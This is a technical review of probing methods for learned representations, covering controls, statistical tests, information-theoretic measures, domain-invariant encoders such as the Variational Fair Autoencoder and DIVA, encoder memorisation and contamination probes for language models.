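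A control is more useful when the same groups appear in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching in a state will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, keeping each position's success rate the same. Against this second control, all 50 of the main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent control for hospitals would shuffle the hospital labels among scans with the same diagnosis. This would preserve the correlation between hospital and disease,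 so the probe would have to score higher than that correlation alone allows.

Selectivity can mislead when read as a measure of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The reason is that the code usually contains the identity of the word, which is most of what a probe needs to learn the random tags, even though the tags themselves are absent, as the control task assumes. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same code.

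### How much of the score could be luck

Suppose a domain probe is right for 55% of the held-out examples in a balanced set. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy a measured on n examples is

$$a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the interval runs from about 52% to 58%, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. With 100 examples, it runs from about 45% to 65%, so the result is compatible with the code containing no hospital information.

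The formula assumes independent examples, but predictions for scans of the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, then 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients, give about as much precision as 180 independent scans, and the interval widens to about 48% to 62%. The analyst can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole patients, with all their scans, and recomputing the accuracy each time.

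Both methods treat the fitted probe as fixed, though another fitting set would have given a different one. A permutation test includes this variation. The analyst shuffles the hospital labels, repeats the whole procedure from fitting to scoring, including the choice of λ, and does this B times. If T is the real score and T_b the score after shuffle b, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{1+B}.$$

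If four of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, p is 0.005. When each patient attends only one hospital, the analyst should shuffle the hospital labels among patients, so that all of a patient's scans get the same label. If the data are unbalanced, the analyst should also shuffle only within each diagnosis.

In its simulations, *Excess Separability* compared the permutation test with resampling the scored items while keeping the probe fixed. The target false-alarm rate was 5% for both. The rate for resampling rose as high as 8.7% in some settings, while the rate for the permutation test stayed between 2.0% and 2.5%. Refitting the probe for hundreds of shuffles can be slow, so the study used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to labels of +1 and −1 by penalised least squares. Its predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each shuffle takes only one multiplication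 by that matrix.

A baseline is also an estimate, so any comparison with it should account for its error. In the same study, subtracting an estimated baseline from the probe scores gave one significant result, with p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 after accounting for how much the baseline varied across random splits. A claim that a probe beats the raw input by two points should therefore include an interval for the difference, computed on the same examples.

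Results also vary between encoders, because two training runs of one architecture can produce codes that reveal different amounts of information. On the boron task, the accuracy of Wheeler and colleagues' trained ResNets had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across five runs, so a three-point gap between two methods, each trained once, would be weak evidence that the methods differ. A claim about a training method therefore requires training several encoders and reporting the spread of their results. An audit of one hospital's model needs only that model's encoder, because the claim is about that model alone.

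Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so the probe's random seed does not matter. The seed can affect a neural-network probe's result. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, fitted a network with two hidden layers to each of two ELMo layers. With one seed, the first layer had the higher accuracy (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another, the second did (97.48% against 97.38%).

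### How strong the probe should be

Hewitt and Liang favoured probes that have little room to learn a task by themselves. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the reverse. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information I(d; z), the average reduction in uncertainty about d that comes from seeing z. No probe measures it directly, but each one gives a lower bound:

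$$I(d;z)\;\ge\;H(d)-\text{log loss of the probe},$$

where H(d) is the uncertainty before seeing the code, one bit for two equally common hospitals. If logistic regression has a log loss of 0.7 bits on new examples, the code holds at least 0.3 bits about the hospital. If a neural network gets down to 0.4, the code holds at least 0.6. A weaker probe can only underestimate, so on this view the analyst should search widely and report the best probe found. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to punish memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and point out that a simple lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task.

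An alternative to the control task is a control function, which strips the code of everything except some simple ingredient, such as the identity of the word. The experimenter then reports how much more information the full code gives about the label than the stripped code does. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A search over 50 candidate networks per estimate reduced it to 0.23 bits with codes from the language model BERT and 0.39 bits with ordinary word vectors. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so even this broad search did not find the best probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that control tasks and control functions are equivalent if the control is randomised.

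By the information-theoretic argument, if no two inputs share a code, the code contains exactly as much information as the input. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would then give the same score for every such encoder, trained or untrained, and we would learn nothing about any of them. People usually want to know how easily they can extract the information, which Pimentel and colleagues left to future work.

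Voita and Titov offered a way to measure it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the codes of 1,000 scans, but only Alice knows the hospitals and has to send them to Bob. She sends the first block of labels at one bit each. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use its probabilities to compress the next one, refit on everything sent so far, and continue. For K domains and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total length is

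$$t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(d_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where θ_i is the probe fitted to the first t_i examples. Suppose that for one code the probe needs 100 scans before it can predict the rest at 0.3 bits each. The message takes 100 + 270 = 370 bits. If another code requires 500 scans to reach the same quality, and the probe is no better than guessing until then, the message takes 500 + 150 = 650 bits. The final accuracy may be identical, but the hospital is much easier to learn from the first code.

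On the part-of-speech data, this description length was more reliable than accuracy. With ELMo's input layer, the two-hidden-layer probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which would suggest that the random tags were better represented. But sending the real tags took 173 kilobits, against 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated a trained encoder from a randomised one more clearly than accuracy did. The trained encoder took 192 kilobits and the randomised one 294, while their accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%.

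A study's conclusion about a latent code can depend on how flexible the probe is. Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, trained an image generator with a latent code similar to a variational autoencoder's and compared that code with an existing autoencoder's. Linear probes for ImageNet categories scored 8.00% on the existing code and 9.07% on the new one, while nonlinear probes scored 12.34% and 27.96%. The new code is far more informative about the category, but a linear probe can use little of the added information. A more flexible probe can also score slightly lower. On codes from the untrained PointNet, Wheeler and colleagues' nonlinear probe scored 99.3% at identifying the magnesium decays, and their linear probe scored 99.8%.

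How strong the probe should be depends on the claim being tested. To support a claim that the code no longer contains information about the hospital, use the strongest classifiers available, because some domain information is visible only to nonlinear ones and a weak probe could miss it. To find out what the diagnostic model's linear head could read, use a linear probe, even if a deep network could extract more. In either case, Hewitt and Liang would report selectivity alongside accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues would report the lowest log loss found in a wide search over probes, along with the gain over a control. Voita and Titov would report the description length, which can be computed by fitting the same kind of probe repeatedly on growing portions of the data.

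## Reading the label score and the domain score together

Fitting one probe for the label and another for the domain to the same code gives two scores. Each is either above its baseline or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The conclusions below assume balanced examples, because otherwise a correlation between the label and the domain can by itself raise either score.

### The four outcomes

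If the label is decodable and the domain is not, a linear head can use the code to predict the diagnosis but not the hospital. Designers of domain-generalization methods aim for this result, but it holds only for the kind of classifier the analyst tried.

If both the label and the domain are decodable, the head could rely on either, and the scores don't show which it uses. Many ordinary models give this result, including the pathology models that de Jong and colleagues examined. Sevetlidis produced it deliberately on two collections of object images, using the construction in which the head ignores an appended domain.

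If the domain is decodable and the label is not, the model probably has a problem. A linear head is one of the classifiers the label probe could have learned, so if a well-fitted probe gets only 50% on balanced scans, the head can't do much better on them. Any accuracy the head has on unbalanced scans must then come mostly from the correlation between hospital and disease. The same result is desirable in a code meant to hold only the domain.

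If the probes can decode neither the label nor the domain, the analyst can conclude little from the scores. The encoder may give every input the same code, or the probes may have been fitted incorrectly. The analyst should check the model's own predictions. If the model's prediction head predicts the diagnostic label well from this code, the code contains label information that the probe missed. A low domain score therefore counts in an encoder's favour only when the label score on the same code is high.

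### How the Variational Fair Autoencoder works

Louizos and colleagues designed the Variational Fair Autoencoder to keep label information in the code and remove domain information. The model treats each input as caused by two independent variables, the domain d and the code z₁, and its decoder receives both. If the inputs are photographs of faces and the domain is the lighting direction, the decoder gets the lighting direction from d. The code z₁ therefore doesn't need to include it, and the usual penalty on the code discourages repeating it there. The encoder also receives d, so anyone using the model must know the domain of each new input.

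This alone could also remove the label when label and domain are correlated. To prevent that, Louizos and colleagues trained a logistic-regression head on z₁ to predict the label. Against the leak that the correlation can still cause, they added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy. For N₀ codes z from one domain and N₁ codes z′ from another, it is

$$\ell=\Big\lVert\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\psi(z_i)-\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j=1}^{N_1}\psi(z'_j)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

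Here ψ replaces each code with 500 cosines of random weighted sums of its numbers. Using cosines lets the penalty also detect differences in spread, while comparing the codes directly would detect only differences between their averages. Suppose one number averages zero at both hospitals, with a standard deviation of 1 at hospital A and 3 at hospital B. Its cosine averages 0.61 at A and 0.01 at B, so the penalty is above zero. With more than two domains, the penalty compares each domain's codes with the codes of all domains together.

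Louizos and colleagues checked z₁ by fitting two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, to predict the domain from it. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and can detect nonlinear patterns such as a difference in spread. They took the label score from the model's own head, which is close to a linear probe because it is also a logistic regression on z₁.

### Lighting and identity in photographs of faces

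In the photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, identity is the label and lighting is the domain. Logistic regression predicted lighting with an accuracy of 0.961 from the raw pixels and 0.565 from z₁, while the random forest's accuracy fell from 0.952 to 0.435. Accuracy on identity rose from 0.78 to 0.846. Louizos and colleagues concluded that they were "effectively removing" the lighting from the code.

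The conclusion depends on the chance level, which is missing from their results table. Lighting has five states, so their remark that chance is easy to find because the nuisance variable is binary does not apply here. The training images come from *Learning unbiased features* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2014), which used one image of each person for each lighting direction. That makes 190 images, 38 per direction, and knowing who is in a picture does not help to predict its lighting. Chance and the label-only baseline are therefore both 0.2. The test images may be less evenly divided, but a probe fitted to balanced images should not favour any direction, and guesses spread evenly over five directions are right 20% of the time whatever the mix of test images.

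The linear probe predicted the domain, which here is the lighting, from the Variational Fair Autoencoder's code with an accuracy of 0.565, nearly three times the 0.2 expected from guessing. The probe's advantage over guessing fell from 0.761 to 0.365, so 48% of it remained. The autoencoder made the lighting harder to decode, but both the label and the lighting were still decodable from its code.

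Much of the reduction may not come from the design. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) trained an ordinary identity classifier on the same photographs, with no mechanism for removing lighting information. A two-layer network predicted the lighting from the classifier's code with an accuracy of only 0.60, while accuracy on identity was 0.90. Learning to recognise faces apparently removes much of the lighting information anyway. The encoders and probes differed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, comparing a new method only with raw pixels would credit the method with the whole reduction.

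That study's method first appeared in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It divides the code into a part for the label and a part for everything else, and needs no lighting labels in training. The lighting accuracy was 0.24 from the label part and 0.89 from the other part. Jaiswal and colleagues called this "complete removal" of the lighting from the label part, and the 2019 version changed this to "nearly complete removal". The later wording is better because, with 1,096 test images, the 95% confidence interval for 0.24 runs from about 0.215 to 0.265, which excludes 0.2.

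In *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) calculated an encoder from a formula instead of training one iteratively. Its code scored at chance on lighting and 86% on identity, so recognising these people does not require the lighting information that remained in the Variational Fair Autoencoder's code. They also tried the reverse, keeping lighting and removing identity.

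| Code | Identity (chance 3%) | Lighting (chance 20%) | Decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | 78% | 96% | both |
| ordinary identity classifier | 90% | 60% | both |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 85% | 57% | both |
| label part of Jaiswal and colleagues' code | 95% | 24% | identity, with a trace of lighting |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, keeping identity | 86% | 20% | identity only |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, keeping lighting | 3% | 96% | lighting only |

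### Product categories in reviews

Louizos and colleagues also tested their model on Amazon reviews, where the label is whether a review is positive and the domain is one of four product categories. They ran 12 experiments, one for each ordered pair of categories, using sentiment labels from the first category only. Sentiment accuracy on the second category was between 0.720 and 0.850. Accuracy at telling the two categories apart was 0.562 to 0.599 with logistic regression and 0.533 to 0.562 with the random forest, where chance is 0.5.

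Domain accuracy moved "towards random chance", as the paper says, but did not reach it. All 24 scores were above 0.5, whereas luck alone would put about half of them below it. If each test used 800 held-out reviews, the 95% interval for the lowest linear score would run from about 0.53 to 0.60. The domain therefore remained weakly decodable. The table has no domain scores for the raw reviews, so it does not show how far the scores fell. For the raw reviews, an appendix plots only the proxy A-distance, a rescaled version of the domain classifier's error.

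The linear score for the pair kitchen and electronics was 0.565, the same as for lighting, but the two results are very different. To compare scores with different chance levels, an analyst can rescale an accuracy a with chance level c:

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The domain score is 0.13 for the reviews and 0.46 for the faces, so the probe recovered much more domain information from the faces' code. The same caution applies when comparing a label score with a domain score, because identity has 38 possible answers and lighting only five.

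The random forest scored lower than logistic regression on the faces and on every pair of categories, although it can represent more complicated patterns. This is probably because each split in a tree uses only one number from the code, while logistic regression can combine weak evidence from all 50. A linear probe is therefore still needed even when a more flexible classifier scores low.

### Sensitive variables in personal data

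The random forest did find something on the Adult data, which cover 45,222 people. The label is whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the domain is a sensitive variable that should not affect the prediction. Louizos and colleagues call this variable age in their text, but the caption of their Adult plot refers to men and women, and Sadeghi and colleagues also list it as gender.

Louizos and colleagues compared their model with *Learning Fair Representations*, a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues that assigns people to clusters and is designed to spread each group evenly across them. The older method had the best label accuracy on Adult and the smallest difference between the groups' predictions, but the random forest could still predict the sensitive variable from its code. Louizos and colleagues credit the forest with revealing this, so an analyst who used only logistic regression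 would probably have missed it. They judged their own model best at removing the variable while keeping most of the label information, but they published the scores as bar charts without numbers.

Sadeghi and colleagues later published results for both methods, using a two-layer network as the domain classifier. The network predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy from the raw data and 67.0% from either method's code, compared with 67.4% from always guessing the more common gender. By this measure neither code reveals gender, but the random forest's result for the older method shows why one classifier scoring at the majority-class baseline is not enough to establish that.

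On the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people, neither probe could predict the sensitive variable from any of the codes. But predictions made from the older method's code still differed between the groups. Predictions that depend only on a code can differ between groups only if the code contains information about the group. Either the probes missed that information or the difference arose by chance in a small sample.

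The Health data show why a domain score needs a label score beside it. The task was to predict which of 147,473 patients would spend time in hospital in the following year, and only 15% did. Every classifier seems to have predicted that nobody would, which gives the majority-class baseline accuracy of about 85%. From the Variational Fair Autoencoder's code, the random forest could predict the patient's age better than chance, but logistic regression could not. The label scores give no evidence that the code contained anything useful about hospital stays, so logistic regression's low score on age is not a success by itself.

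### DIVA and the table for a split code

DIVA, the model of Ilse and colleagues, gives the domain its own code instead of trying to remove domain information from a single code. Three encoders compute a label code z_y, a domain code z_d and a code z_x for the remaining variation, and one decoder rebuilds the image from all three. Training pulls z_y towards a distribution learned for the image's class and z_d towards one learned for its domain. One head predicts the label from z_y, and another predicts the domain from z_d. The training objective does not directly penalise domain information in z_y. Unlike the Variational Fair Autoencoder, DIVA does not need the domain as an input, so it can encode an image from an unknown hospital.

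The two training heads can show that z_y contains the label and z_d contains the domain. To show that the label is only in z_y and the domain only in z_d, an analyst has to probe each of the three codes for both targets. The table lists the six scores that DIVA's design implies alongside the evidence that Ilse and colleagues give.

| Code | Label score should be | Domain score should be | Label accuracy, malaria cells | Domain evidence, plots of digits |
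|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_y | high | at baseline | 93.0% | no visible clusters by angle |
| z_d | at baseline | high | 85.6% | five clusters, one per angle |
| z_x | at baseline | at baseline | 81.6% | one number correlated with the angle |
| majority class | | | 88.0% | |

Ilse and colleagues plotted codes for handwritten digits rotated by five different angles, with the digit as the label and the angle as the domain. They limited each code to two numbers so that they could plot it directly. The points for z_y formed ten clusters, one per digit, and the points for z_d formed five. They concluded that z_y contained only label information and z_d only domain information.

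The plots are weaker evidence than that. A linear probe could detect a small, consistent shift between angles within a cluster of digits, but a reader cannot see one in a plot. The models that Ilse and colleagues compared with other methods had 64 numbers in each code, so the plots do not show what those codes contain. The plots also show some mixing in z_x, where one of the two numbers was correlated with the rotation angle and images of the digit 1 clustered in one corner.

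The appendix adds classifiers for the label, but not for the domain. The data were images of 5,922 blood cells from ten patients, with each patient treated as a domain. The label was whether a cell was infected with malaria. Ilse and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the codes from nine patients, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each patient. The table gives the average accuracies over the ten patients. Within rounding, the network did no better from either z_d or z_x than always choosing the majority class, and for one patient its accuracy from z_x was only 56.3%.

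This supports the claim that z_y holds the label information that works for new patients, but it does not establish that z_d and z_x hold no label information. A new patient's cells may have an unfamiliar colour, which would move their codes away from those the network was trained on, so a rule that worked within each training patient could fail. Accuracy is also a poor measure when nearly nine cells in ten belong to one class. Ilse and colleagues used AUC in their main malaria comparison for this reason, and it would have been a better choice here too.

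Filling in the domain column requires a different split of the data, because a probe cannot predict a patient who was absent from its fitting examples. Each patient's cells have to be divided between the fitting and held-out sets. The most important missing score is for predicting the patient from z_y, because z_y is the only code that DIVA uses to make a diagnosis.

### Split codes in recent studies

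Two studies of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, come closer to a complete table. *Subject Representation Learning from EEG using Graph Convolutional Variational Autoencoders* (2025) splits the code into one part for the person and one for everything else, and measures how well each part predicts both the person and the task. *Estimating the Event-Related Potential from Few EEG Trials* (2025) uses boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method, to classify the person and the task from its codes. It presents the results as confusion matrices, which show how often each class was predicted for each true class. A confusion matrix can reveal a leak that affects only a few classes and barely changes overall accuracy.

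*Latent Multi-view Learning for Robust Environmental Sound Representations* (2025) condenses the comparison into differences. Its model should put the source of a sound in a private code z_p and the sensor that recorded it in a shared code z_s. For the source, the measure is

$$\Delta=\text{score of the source from }z_p-\text{score of the source from }z_s,$$

and a positive value is desirable. The difference hides the two levels. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give the same result as scores of 0.3 and 0.1, but in the first case the shared code still carries a great deal about the source. An analyst should therefore report both scores and their baselines along with the difference.

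Studies of medical records often compare the weights of the two probes instead of their scores. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) fits a linear classifier for the label and another for the domain, then computes the cosine of the angle between their weights. A cosine near zero means the two probes use nearly perpendicular directions. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* does the same and interprets a low cosine for its domain code as a sign that the code contains little label information.

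The label probe and the domain probe can both be accurate even when the cosine between their weight vectors is zero. Suppose a code consists of two numbers, the diagnosis and the hospital. Each probe puts all its weight on the number it predicts, so the cosine is zero, yet both probes are always right. In a long code the cosine will also be small if the probes have learned nothing, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. Accuracy or a similar score is therefore needed to show whether the label and domain are decodable. If they are, the cosine can show whether they share a direction.

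Scoring each probe on the other's task is another way to check for overlap. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this for concepts such as the subject area and sentiment of a text, using linear probes on the middle layers of two language models. Each probe was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. These codes were not split, and every concept could be decoded from the same vector. The chance scores show that a probe for subject area does not also pick up sentiment, but not that the code lacks information about either.

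The skin-lesion study *Decodable but Not Accessible* tests whether the part of the code meant for the label still contains domain information. Its models divide each image's code into a lesion part and a context part. A second network is trained to predict from the lesion part which of two image collections a picture came from, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Logistic regression fitted afterwards still identified the collection with an average AUC of 0.72 to 0.75, and a random forest reached 0.80 to 0.82. The forest also outperformed the linear probe on the Variational Fair Autoencoder's code for the Health data, but not for the faces or the reviews. Strengthening the penalty for separating the lesion and context parts did not significantly change any of the scores.

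An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same study gave an AUC of 0.998 with logistic regression. Its code had 2,048 numbers, compared with 16 in the lesion part, and its training also differed in other ways, so the difference in AUC does not isolate the effect of training against the domain. An AUC above 0.5 also does not prove that the lesion part contains traces of the camera or the clinic, because a probe can partly predict the collection from the disease if the two collections contain different proportions of each diagnosis. Fitting the domain probes separately within each diagnosis would remove that explanation.

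## Using probes to find overfitting to examples and to domains

A probe that predicts the label well on familiar data often does worse on new data. The probe may have overfitted the examples used to fit it. The encoder may have memorised its training examples, making their codes easier to classify than those of new images. Or the probe may have learned a pattern that holds only in the training domains. These problems can occur together, but they have different remedies. Overfitting in the probe can be reduced with more fitting examples or a larger penalty, memorisation by the encoder with different training, and reliance on domain-specific patterns with data from more hospitals.

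### Changing one thing at a time

In an invented example, a team has trained an encoder on chest X-rays from three hospitals. A pneumonia probe reaches a cross-validated accuracy of 0.99 on the codes of those training images, 0.84 on fresh images from the same hospitals, and 0.66 at a new hospital. Half the patients in every set have pneumonia, so guessing gives 0.5. The table adds two invented scores that help to locate the problem.

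| Probe fitted to | Probe scored on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the encoder's training images | the same images | 1.00 |
| the encoder's training images | other training images of the encoder | 0.99 |
| fresh images, same hospitals | other fresh images, same hospitals | 0.84 |
| fresh images, same hospitals | images from a new hospital | 0.66 |
| images from the new hospital | other images from the new hospital | 0.82 |

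The probe overfits the codes of the encoder's training images very little, since its score falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. The fall from 0.99 to 0.84 points to overfitting by the encoder. Both scores come from images that the probe had not seen, but the encoder had already trained on the images that gave 0.99, with their labels. The two sets of images used to fit the probe should be the same size. Codes of fresh images are often messier, so the probe may also overfit them more. If doubling the number of fresh fitting images raised the score from 0.84 to 0.89, part of the gap would have come from the probe.

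The fall from 0.84 to 0.66 shows that the probe's boundary does not suit the new hospital. A probe fitted there reaches 0.82, so the code still contains label information, and refitting would recover most of the loss. If the new probe had also reached only 0.66 despite having enough examples, the problem would be the encoder, because a linear classifier could not predict the label well from its code at that hospital.

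A probe's boundary can fail even when the code separates the classes perfectly. Suppose the code is a single number, −1 for healthy patients and +1 for those with pneumonia, and the probe's threshold is 0. If the new hospital's scanner adds 2 to every code, healthy patients get +1 and the others get +3. The probe then classifies everyone as ill and is right half the time, although its AUC is still 1. The analyst should therefore also report the AUC at the new hospital. If it is high, changing the offset b may be enough to correct the probe.

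Wheeler and colleagues refitted probes in this way when they moved encoders between two particle detectors that differed in size and design. On the oxygen data, a ResNet trained at the other detector gave 69.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 70.1% from one trained on oxygen and well above the 60.1% from random weights, so the code lost very little from the change of detector.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five pretrained encoders on distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia in a Korean collection of 1,187 EEG recordings. Even with new probes fitted to this collection, the encoders had AUCs between 0.527 and 0.677, averaged over the three classes, while simple hand-designed features gave 0.734. The recordings therefore contained diagnostic information that the probes could not get from the codes. In a separate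 comparison, one of the encoders scored 0.570 with its trained weights and 0.667 with random ones.

### When the fresh images are simply harder

The probe score may have fallen from 0.99 to 0.84 because the fresh images are harder, rather than because the encoder memorised anything. We can check this by probing a second encoder that trained on neither set. If its score also falls by 0.15 on the fresh images, difficulty explains the gap.

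*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) divides ImageNet's test images by whether near-copies of them appeared in the training data of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text. OpenCLIP's accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher on the images with near-copies than on the rest. The study attributes the difference to exposure in training. But images that circulate widely on the web may also be easier to recognise, and testing a model that had never seen them could show how much this contributes to the difference.

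*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) includes such a comparison. Its measure is based on distances between codes and is higher when codes for the same type of tissue lie close together, even if the tissue comes from different hospitals. An encoder called Midnight-12k, trained only on a public archive of tumour images, scored 2.5 times as high on cases from the archive as on other cases. However, every encoder scored higher on the archive's cases, including one trained on ordinary photographs, which scored 1.21 times as high. The median ratio was 1.36 for the nine encoders trained on the archive and 1.26 for the rest. Midnight-12k still led without the archive's cases, so the study concludes that overlap "amplifies, rather than creates" its advantage.

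### How an encoder makes random labels separable

Suppose a team labels 50,000 images by coin toss and trains a large network until it predicts every label correctly. Nothing in the images predicts a coin toss, so the network has to memorise the labels. Its head is a linear classifier on a code of, say, 512 numbers. Cover's result implies that a flat boundary has almost no chance of fitting that many random labels if the codes don't depend on them. The encoder must therefore have moved each image's code to the correct side of the boundary for its label. A linear probe can then separate the training codes as well as the head does.

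Cross-validating the probe does not expose this overfitting. If the encoder has gathered the codes for "heads" around one point and those for "tails" around another, a probe fitted to 40,000 of the images will predict the remaining 10,000 coin tosses almost perfectly, because the encoder was trained on those labels even though the probe was not. On fresh images with new coin tosses, the same probe will be right half the time.

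Researchers use the term neural collapse for this gathering of codes around one point per class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) distinguishes collapse on the training set from collapse on test data, which would require the code of each new image to land at the point for its correct class. Collapse on the training set does not imply collapse on test data, so neat clusters of training codes are no evidence that the codes of new images will fall into the right clusters.

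Ordinary training does not always make the codes of each class collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measures how tightly the codes of each class cluster in an image model and a language model, each on two standard datasets. Even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, the codes had not collapsed, and their spread was comparable on training and held-out data. The gap between training and held-out codes may therefore be small, but the analyst has to measure it.

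Alain and Bengio warned that probe results would be "entirely meaningless" for a network that had fitted random labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested this by training networks on partly randomised labels. Their main probe represents the codes of each class by a subspace (a flat region through the origin) and assigns a new code to the class whose subspace is at the smallest angle to that code. They also tried logistic regression and four other probes, which gave broadly similar results.

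In one experiment with handwritten digits, 80% of the training labels were redrawn at random, which changed about 72% of all the labels. The network trained on them was 34% accurate on fresh digits, but a probe on one of its later layers, fitted to the same corrupted labels, was over 80% accurate. The probe could do this because the correct digit was still the most common label for each kind of image. For example, about 28% of images of a 3 were labelled 3, while about 8% had each wrong label. In many of the networks, probes on later layers also came close to perfect accuracy on the corrupted training labels, so a code can carry information about both memorised labels and real ones.

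Even when the encoder was trained with every label redrawn, a probe given the true labels afterwards reached 95% on fresh digits. This is less impressive given that logistic regression on the raw pixels of these digits gets about 92%, so much of the information may simply have survived the encoder. Still, the results show that Alain and Bengio's warning was too broad, because it applies to scores on the encoder's own training examples, and a score on fresh images remains informative.

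The choice of layer matters here too. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks trained on random labels with randomly altered versions of each image, such as crops. A nearest-neighbour probe, which gives each code the label of the codes most similar to it, predicted the random labels better than guessing only in the projector, a small network between the encoder and the output. Probes for the true labels did well throughout the encoder and much worse in the projector. A network can therefore memorise labels in its last few layers while an earlier code stays almost unchanged.

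### Keeping the probe's data away from the encoder

The probe should be fitted and scored on examples that the encoder never saw. Scoring on fresh examples avoids the inflated score of 0.99. A probe fitted to memorised codes may rely on directions that separate the classes only in the encoder's training set, in which case its score on fresh images will understate the class information in the code. The team in the example should set aside some patients for the probe before training the encoder.

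This is harder with an encoder that someone else trained. Zare checked published lists of training data and found that one of the five EEG encoders had trained on parts of two of the test collections. The problem is widespread in pathology. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compares public training collections with four benchmarks built from the same tumour archive and finds substantial overlap in patients and even more in hospitals. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports that, in the worst cases, one training collection included every patient in one benchmark's test set and 92.3% of those in another. Removing shared patients would still leave shared hospitals, which a linear probe could identify from the codes of two encoders with AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980. A clean test needs collections that share neither patients nor hospitals with the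 training data, and *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* names three benchmarks from outside the archive that meet this condition.

### Probing for contamination

A probe can also test for memorisation directly, by predicting from the code whether an example was in the training data. With language models, the usual concern is benchmark contamination, where the model has trained on questions later used to test it. Researchers train the probe to distinguish a suspect set of questions from a reference set that the model has not seen. But the probe will use any difference between the two sets, including differences in topic or style unrelated to memorisation.

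*Excess Separability* shows how large this problem can be. WikiMIA, a common test set for such methods, takes its "seen" texts from before a model's training cutoff and its "unseen" texts from after it. A classifier using surface features, such as character sequences, length and punctuation, told them apart with a balanced accuracy of about 86% without using the model under test. On the training and validation parts of the Pile, a public text collection, the same kind of classifier scored between 49% and 52%. The study therefore accepts a reference set only if someone reading the texts could not tell seen from unseen better than chance, which a random split made before training guarantees.

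As another control, the probe receives the code computed at the end of the question, before the model has processed the answer. A code computed after the answer could reflect whether the model assigns that answer a high probability, and the probe might then detect easy questions instead of familiar ones.

The remaining control compares layers. Surface differences are already present at the embedding layer, before the model has combined any words, whereas a memory of the question should appear deeper in the network. The test statistic is

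$$T=\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\,\big(A_\ell-A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\big),\qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell=0,$$

where A_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer ℓ and the weights w_ℓ rise with depth. Because they sum to zero, adding the same amount to the accuracy at every layer changes nothing. The placebo accuracies come from splitting the reference set in two by some surface feature, such that the halves are about as easy to tell apart at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference sets are. The model has seen neither half, so any rise in placebo accuracy with depth comes from surface differences alone. Such changes can be large: on WikiMIA, placebo accuracy varied by up to 29 points across layers.

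The most demanding test used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had taken a random subset of questions from PIQA, a benchmark on everyday physical reasoning, and inserted each into the training data either 7 or 50 times. Surface features could not separate these questions from the ones left out, and the probe found no reliable evidence of contamination in either model. The only result that looked significant came from the model with 7 copies, where the signal should have been weaker, and it was no longer significant once the uncertainty in the placebo was included. The study treats the 50-copy model as having clearly memorised the questions. If so, a linear probe can miss memorisation, and a negative result does not show that an encoder is free of it.

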